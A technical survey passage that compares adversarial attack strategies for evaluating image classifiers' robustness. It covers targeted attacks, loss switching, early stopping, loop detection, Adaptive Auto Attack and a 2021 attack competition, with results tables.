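Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, report a test in which the targeted attack had the smaller budget. Their attack combines APGD's step-size rule with the plain gap between the target's logit and the true one. They ran it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. (The step count for the middle targeted version assumes 20 steps per run, as in the other short versions.)

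| Attack | Most steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 or more | 48.58% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 100 or more | 48.85% |
| 3 targets, 20 steps each | 60 | 46.69% |
| 9 targets, 20 steps each | 180 | 46.21% |
| 9 targets, 100 steps each | 900 | 46.12% |

Running 20 steps against each of three targets, 60 in total, lowered accuracy by 1.9 points more than an untargeted attack of at least 100 steps. Increasing the number of targets from three to nine tripled the budget and lowered accuracy by another 0.48 points. Then increasing the steps per target from 20 to 100 multiplied the budget by five and lowered accuracy by a further 0.09 points. After the first 60 steps, adding targets was a far better use of compute on this model than lengthening the runs.

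### How many targets to try

With 100 steps per run, targeting every wrong class once takes 900 steps on CIFAR-10, 9,900 on CIFAR-100 and 99,900 on ImageNet. When there are many classes, evaluators therefore target only the wrong classes that score highest on the original image, which they can rank with one forward pass.

Gao and colleagues measured how much less often the attack succeeds with this shortcut. The table shows its successes and running time, each as a share of the all-target attack's.

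| Dataset | Top 3 targets: successes | Top 3: time | Top 5 targets: successes | Top 5: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 33.6% | 99.78% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.49% | 3.1% | 99.82% | 5.1% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 98.78% | 33.3% | 99.67% | 55.5% |

On CIFAR-100, three targets are enough for all but the most demanding tests. On CIFAR-10, the successes lost by using fewer targets are not negligible. The full attack succeeds on a little over half of the images, so losing 0.87% of its successes raises measured robust accuracy by about 0.45 points. That is about as much as the whole gain from targeting in Gowal and colleagues' long test on Mądry and colleagues' model.

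Gao and colleagues attack the target classes in order of their scores and stop at the first success. Ranking the classes by their scores on an adversarial image instead of the original image gave only a slight improvement.

A few well-chosen targets may help more when there are many classes. On an ImageNet model, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 27.7% by targeting nine of the 999 wrong classes, one per run, compared with 32.0% for five untargeted runs. Sriramanan and colleagues found that a version of GAMA aimed at the top five wrong classes was clearly stronger than ordinary GAMA on ImageNet but only marginally stronger on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The targeted version presumably used five times as many steps on each dataset.

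One possible reason is that an untargeted attack with many classes to choose from can drift between them without raising any of them above the true class. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes this drift as especially strong on ImageNet. The paper studies attacks that don't use the model's gradients, and proposes committing to one target early in the run.

### Changing the loss within a run

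An attack can also use several losses one after another without restarting. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide a single 100-step run into equal stages, each with its own loss and starting where the previous one ended. The two-stage version maximizes cross-entropy for 50 steps and the margin loss for the next 50.

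They tested this on 25 robust models, using plain sign steps of ε/4 and starting from the original image, so the results involve no randomness. The two-stage attack beat 100 steps of either loss alone on every model. On average, it lowered accuracy by 1.05 points more than the better of the two on CIFAR-10, 0.81 more on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 more on ImageNet.

The attack works better when cross-entropy comes first. Adding DLR as a third stage changed little, and switching between the margin loss and DLR was no better than using the margin loss alone, probably because the two losses are so similar. Antoniou and colleagues also measured how far the image moved at each step. The movements soon became small under a single loss but jumped when the loss changed, which suggests that switching moves a stalled run into a new area.

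A second experiment, by Antoniou and colleagues, addresses the split more directly. It compared three ways to use 100 steps on 15 CIFAR-10 models: one run with one loss, two separate 50-step runs with different losses, and one run that switches losses halfway. Two separate runs beat the best single-loss run on all 15 models, by a median of 0.72 points. Switching within one run beat two separate runs on all 15, by a median of another 0.26 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from using two different losses, and a smaller part from continuing where the first loss stopped.

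Five models appear in both this paper and Croce and Hein's, which allows a rough comparison between the switching attack and targeting. The switching attack in this table uses all three losses, with a step size that starts each stage at 2ε and then shrinks.

| CIFAR-10 model | APGD, 5 untargeted runs (500 steps) | APGD, 9 targets (900 steps) | Switching losses, 1 run (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
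| Carmon and colleagues' model | 60.64% | 59.54% | 59.72% |
| Adversarial training after pre-training | 56.96% | 54.94% | 55.20% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 52.65% | 49.32% | 49.87% |
| YOPO, a faster adversarial training | 47.33% | 44.85% | 45.17% |
| TRADES | 54.04% | 53.10% | 53.26% |

One switching run beat five untargeted APGD runs on all five models. It came within 0.6 points of the targeted attack while using a ninth as many steps. Repeating the switching run from five random starts lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.19 points on the 15 models.

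Switching losses may also help when one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem. If the true class's logit has a much larger gradient than the wrong class's, nearly every step mainly lowers the true class's logit, and the run may never raise the wrong class's logit enough to change the prediction.

Giving each restart a fixed target class doesn't solve this problem. On 12 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models tested, MultiTargeted came within 0.6 percentage points of targeted APGD. But a model trained by adversarial interpolation kept 66.30% accuracy under MultiTargeted and only 37.53% under targeted APGD, and on three other models the gap was between 6 and 19 points. The attacks also used different step sizes, which could account for some of the difference.

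Their Margin Decomposition attack uses just one of the two logits for the first 20 of its 100 steps, alternating between them from run to run, and then uses the full margin loss. With the same step-size schedule, Antoniou and colleagues' attack was stronger on 13 of 15 models, although it doesn't separate the two logits. They suggest that the benefit may come from switching itself. But their 15 models don't include the four on which MultiTargeted failed badly, so imbalance may still matter on those four.

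A newer attack, *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), changes the loss between stages without restarting, so each stage continues from where the last one ended. It divides 500 steps into four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage. The first stage of each cycle lowers the true class's probability. The other four lower the second- to fifth-ranked probabilities in turn, so that more of the total probability can go to a single wrong class.

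On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images, compared with 57.28% for ten 50-step runs of APGD. On a model trained with MART, another form of adversarial training, SDM beat APGD by five points, but a 500-step Carlini–Wagner attack also beat APGD by more than four, so the choice of loss seems to explain most of that gap. SDM's developers chose its stage lengths through extensive trials and name this dependence on tuning as the method's main limitation.

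*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) retested loss switching on 29 of the most robust public models. One 100-step run of Antoniou and colleagues' attack came within half a point of AutoAttack on 27 of them, with a median gap of 0.24 points.

Xie and colleagues' own attack also switches losses, and they tried adding a second attack to it on ten CIFAR-10 models. Targeted APGD was the most useful addition, lowering accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.23 points on nine models and by 0.52 on the tenth. However, it ran for 900 steps, while most of the alternatives ran for 100. The combined attack was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models and took about a quarter of AutoAttack's time.

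## Changing the split while the attack runs

The splits compared so far fix R and K before the test begins and give every image the same allowance. Most of the compute then goes to images that never break. In the 1,000-step tests in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, the median broken image took two or three steps, while every unbroken image used all 1,000. An attack that adjusts the split as it runs can end unpromising runs early and use the remaining steps elsewhere.

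If the budget caps the steps for each image, steps saved by stopping early on one image cannot be used on another, so stopping early only saves time. If the budget caps the average number of steps per image, the attack can use the saved steps on images that still look breakable.

### Stopping on success

The easiest way to save iterations is to stop attacking an image as soon as the network mislabels it. According to *Stop Walking in Circles!*, the standard PGD code in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) doesn't check for success during a run, so an image mislabeled at step 3 of 1,000 still goes through the other 997.

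Stopping work on each image once the attack succeeds saves more computation when more images break. Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classifies 8,969 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so 1,000 steps on each of those would take 8.97 million gradient evaluations. With stopping on success, the attack used 6.21 million, or 31% fewer. On an undefended network, nearly every image breaks within a few steps, so stopping on success avoids almost all of the computation.

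Once an attack stops on success, breaking the easy images faster saves little computation on a robust model. When Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on Carmon and colleagues' model, 5,953 images survived. At 9,700 passes each, those images account for about 98% of the 58.8 million passes recorded, so skipping every broken image altogether would have saved only about 2%. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that AutoAttack ran up to twice as fast when a quick attack of at most 10 iterations ran first. This doesn't weaken AutoAttack, because its four attacks still run on every image that survives. But a speed-up of that size requires a model on which many images break.

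### Ending runs that loop

The larger saving has to come from unbroken images. Plain PGD with a fixed step size can get part of it by stopping a run once it returns to an earlier perturbation. From there the run would repeat the same loop forever, and none of the points on that loop broke the image the first time, so more steps would not change the result.

The check adds little work. After each step, the attack computes a short fingerprint of the perturbation from its product with a fixed random vector and compares it with those from earlier steps. Two different perturbations could in principle share a fingerprint, which would end a run wrongly, but robust accuracy was identical with and without the check on all 12 models. The table gives the total steps for each test set, in millions. Both versions stop once the attack succeeds.

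| Dataset | Model | Robust accuracy | Steps without loop detection | Steps with it | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 29.11 | 2.68 | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.27% | 29.40 | 2.65 | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12 | 42.70% | 21.41 | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-ConvStem | 55.03% | 27.56 | 16.07 | 41.7% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 67.52% | 33.78 | 2.76 | 91.8% |
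| CIFAR-100 | Improving_edm | 44.93% | 4.53 | 4.45 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 3.90 | 0.17 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 4.83 | 0.18 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving_trades | 40.22% | 4.05 | 3.98 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon and colleagues' model | 62.01% | 6.21 | 3.37 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 5.92 | 0.27 | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 59.61% | 5.97 | 0.22 | 96.4% |

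Savings of around 90% or more are typical, but two models hardly looped at all, and on those the checks made the whole test up to 2% slower. Savings are also lower with a smaller budget, because a short run may finish before it loops. With a cap of 100 steps, the savings on several models were still between 20% and 60%.

The guarantee holds only if the step size is fixed and the model is deterministic. If the attack uses momentum or shrinks its steps, the same perturbation can lead to a different next step, so a repeated perturbation no longer proves that the attack is looping. APGD therefore cannot use the method.

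### End the run or start again?

If a run starts looping before its budget runs out, the attack can either give up on the image or use the remaining steps from a new random start. *Stop Walking in Circles!* compares these two options on the seven CIFAR models, with at most 500 steps per image. The step counts, again in millions, cover only the images that the attack failed to break.

| Model | Accuracy, ending the run | Accuracy, jumping | Steps, ending | Steps, jumping |
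|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 45.02% | 45.03% | 2.23 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 38.68% | 0.16 | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 47.85% | 0.18 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 40.30% | 40.33% | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues' model | 62.02% | 61.92% | 2.14 | 3.10 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 58.78% | 0.26 | 2.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.61% | 59.34% | 0.21 | 2.97 |

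Jumping changed robust accuracy by between +0.03 and −0.34 points. The two increases were on models where the attack rarely loops, and they probably arose because the version with jumps started from a different point. On the CIFAR-10 XCiT-L12, the attack with jumps broke 27 more images but took 2.94 million steps instead of 0.26 million, or about 99,000 additional gradient evaluations per additional image.

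Over all seven models, jumping took about 88,000 additional gradient evaluations per additional broken image. That is a lot, but extending the same runs from 500 to 1,000 steps took nearly a million. For an evaluator who has already decided to use 500 steps of plain PGD on every image, jumping is therefore the better use of the steps left after a loop. If time matters more than the last quarter of a point, ending the run is better.

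The APGD figures in the same test look faulty, as described earlier, but the comparison between ending and jumping uses only the PGD figures, which look sound. On Carmon and colleagues' model, one 500-step run left accuracy at 62.02%, close to the 61.86% that Croce and Hein measured for five 100-step runs with the same step size.

The paper also argues that Croce and Hein's PGD baseline was too weak, because PGD with jumps would have made better use of the same 500 steps. That is plausible where loops form early, but on Carmon and colleagues' model, jumping left robust accuracy at 61.92%, no better than the 61.86% from five fixed restarts. The median unbroken image on that model takes 442 steps to loop, so a cap of 500 leaves little room for a second run.

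### Longer runs on fewer images

Loop detection stops only runs that are certain to fail, while Adaptive Auto Attack (A³) drops whole images that merely look unpromising. Liu and colleagues combined this with the learned starting directions described earlier and with runs that get longer as the test goes on.

After each run, the attack ranks the images by margin loss. It then leaves out those with the lowest losses, where the correct class is still far ahead, and attacks the rest again from new starting points. The share it leaves out, the discard rate, rises by 10 percentage points per run up to 90%, then in two smaller steps to 97%. The number of attack steps starts at 25 and grows by 5 per run until it reaches 50. Every run also has 7 initialisation steps.

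| Run | Discard rate | Initialisation + attack steps | Total so far for an image still under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7 + 25 | 32 |
| 2 | 10% | 7 + 30 | 69 |
| 3 | 20% | 7 + 35 | 111 |
| 4 | 30% | 7 + 40 | 158 |
| 6 | 50% | 7 + 50 | 267 |
| 8 | 70% | 7 + 50 | 381 |
| 10 | 90% | 7 + 50 | 495 |
| 12 | 97% | 7 + 50 | 609 |

The attack uses 32 gradient evaluations on an image it drops after one run and 609 on an image it keeps through all 12. Lengthening the runs also fits restart theory, because an image that has survived several short runs is more likely to need a long one.

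An attack can drop images and still give a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy, provided the evaluator counts every dropped image as robust. Each success is still a real misclassification inside the ε-ball, and dropping a breakable image too soon can only raise the measured accuracy. Removing dropped images from the denominator would break this guarantee, because the percentage would then describe a different set of images that is easier to attack.

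How loose the bound becomes depends on how well the loss identifies images the attack cannot break. Liu and colleagues checked this on five models. They attacked every image for up to 2,000 iterations to find the breakable ones, then attacked again and recorded how those ranked by loss. After 100 iterations the breakable images were in roughly the top 60%, and later in the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. The schedule in the table is cautious by comparison, since it drops 30% of images after 111 gradient evaluations, when the ranking suggests it could drop about 40%.

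Liu and colleagues also added discarding to four attacks that already used learned starting directions. This lowered accuracy by a further 0.04 to 0.40 points on three ordinary robust models. The drop was larger, at 1.2 to 1.7 points, on feature scattering, the defence whose gradients mislead plain PGD, even though the loss might be expected to be a poor guide on such a model. The nominal budget was 500 iterations per image, but the paper doesn't report how many each version actually used, so part of the gain could come from extra compute.

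### A³ against AutoAttack

Liu and colleagues ran A³ on 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, using the same settings for each. Every model had lower robust accuracy under A³ than under AutoAttack, by 0.1 percentage points on average. A³ also used 5.4 times fewer backward passes and 10.4 times fewer forward passes, though AutoAttack's use of Square Attack inflates the second figure.

The advantage in accuracy is small but consistent, ranging from 0.02 points on one CIFAR-100 model to 0.46 on the model with manifold regularisation. A³ also left accuracy 0.02 to 0.14 points lower than AutoAttack did on three adversarially trained ImageNet models, using a little over a third of the backward passes.

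The saving was much smaller on feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial training, where A³ needed only about 1.5 times fewer backward passes. It averaged 525 to 552 gradient evaluations per image on these models, compared with about 200 on most of the other CIFAR-10 models. The published schedule of 12 runs can't explain this, because it would average no more than about 230 even if nearly every correctly classified image stayed unbroken. The attack presumably made extra runs on these models that the paper doesn't describe.

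The same table also includes plain PGD and PGD with ODI, but comparing A³ with them is less fair. Both of those attacks made four runs of 25 steps, so they used at most 100 steps per image. On the first model listed, a WideResNet-70-16, an attack with that cap that stops on success would average only about 70 steps. A³ averaged about 220 gradient evaluations on this model, roughly three times as much compute. Plain PGD left 66.75% accuracy, ODI left 66.06% and A³ left 65.78%. Some of A³'s 0.28-point lead over ODI may come from the extra compute.

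### The 2021 competition

An early version of A³ won a contest whose rules rewarded this kind of reallocation. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and the six best entries. More than 1,600 teams submitted attacks on adversarially trained models. The final round used 15 models the teams had not been able to inspect, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. Each attack's score was the average share of images the models misclassified.

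An attack had to average fewer than 100 backward passes and fewer than 200 forward passes per image. Each backward pass also counted as a forward pass. The whole test had to finish within three hours on one Tesla V100 GPU; 100 steps of ordinary PGD took just under two hours.

Because the cap was an average, an attack could use far more than 100 steps on a few images. The third-placed team estimated that about 50% of images broke easily, about 40% were almost impossible to break, and the remaining 10% decided the ranking. If the easy images break within 5 steps, an attack can use their leftover steps to give every other image 195 steps. If it can also detect the almost unbreakable images after 5 steps and stop there, it can give the remaining 10% 955 steps each.

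| Place | Final score | How the attack used its steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.104 | 17 runs, growing from 10 to 60 steps, without the low-loss images |
| 2 | 50.961 | A short trial attack to choose the loss, then steps moved from broken images to the rest |
| 3 | 50.955 | A filter for hopeless images, then short runs followed by longer ones |
| 4 | 50.895 | Runs of 2 initialisation and 18 attack steps, with a new target class each time |
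| 5 | 50.888 | Many runs of 2 initialisation and 4 attack steps, then long runs from the best points |
| 6 | 50.887 | One 10-step attack to remove easy images, then 20-step runs on the others |

Running the winning schedule in full would take 595 steps per image (17 runs averaging 35 steps), six times the cap. To stay within it, the schedule depended on most images leaving the test early.

The third-placed team identified images it was unlikely to break differently. It first ran five steps with a larger limit, for example 2ε, and then clipped the result back to ε, which broke some images immediately. If an image survived even the larger perturbation, the team assumed that no smaller one would work and dropped it. A five-step attack can't prove that, but the team estimated that it wrongly dropped about 1 in 10,000 images.

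The fifth-placed team used four-fifths of its compute on many very short runs to search for starting points, and the rest on longer runs from the points with the highest losses. It warned that a high loss after a short run only roughly predicts eventual success. Longer trial runs predict it more reliably but leave fewer steps for everything else. The team chose the 4:1 ratio by trial and error.

The second-placed team's attack adapted to the model as well as to the image. It began with 10 iterations of an untargeted attack and then targeted the three most likely wrong classes. If accuracy dropped sharply in the targeted phase, the attack divided its remaining steps among nine target classes. Otherwise, it used them all on the untargeted loss.

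Only 0.22 points separate first place from sixth, or about 22 images in 10,000 on an average model. The fourth-placed team describes runs with a constant length of 20 steps and mentions no rule for dropping hard images, yet it finished ahead of two attacks with more elaborate reallocation. The entries differ in their losses, step sizes and starting points, so the ranking doesn't show which way of reallocating steps is best. The small spread suggests that, among well-built attacks, this choice changes the result by at most a few tenths of a point.

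Other choices mattered more. In the first round, the fourth-placed team's score rose from 46.18 with plain PGD to 51.76 with ODI, and then to 52.23 with target classes and momentum. Replacing ODI's random directions with the outputs of real images brought it to 52.40. The team doesn't give the settings of its plain PGD, which may have been a weak baseline. c0ldstudy's *CVPR Competition 6 Summary* describes an entry that combined ODI with parts of APGD, scored 47.11 and finished 38th. In hindsight, c0ldstudy thought an ideal attack would break the easiest images with a single step, use ODI or APGD on the rest, and change the loss for any it still hadn't broken.

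An average cap may make the measured gap between two models too wide, because it allows a stronger attack on the less robust model's hardest images. Under an average cap of 100 steps, each surviving image can get more than 330 steps if 30% of a model's images survive, but only about 140 if 70% survive. A cap for each image avoids this but leaves the saved steps unused.

### Adapting at other levels

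Later methods apply the same idea within a single step or across a choice of attacks. Spiking-PGD moves compute between layers and steps instead of between images, by reusing a layer's stored output when its input has barely changed. Hou and colleagues found that it saves more computation at smaller values of ε, because the network's internal values change less. They also used it in adversarial training, starting with rough attacks that needed little computation and moving to more exact ones later. The trained network nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, with and without an attack, using under 30% of the computation. An evaluator could in principle combine Spiking-PGD with discarding, but Hou and colleagues tested only attacks that treat all images alike.

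Another approach chooses the attacks before the test begins. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds a suite by adding one attack at a time and then removing redundant ones. For the ℓ∞ limit, it added attacks in seven rounds and kept four, and the resulting suite was stronger than AutoAttack. Building the suite takes many hours of computation, so it is worthwhile only if evaluators reuse the suite on many models.

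A fixed order with early stopping can also save a lot of time without these methods. Gao and colleagues report that their targeted attack achieves results comparable to AutoAttack's in about 3% of the time.
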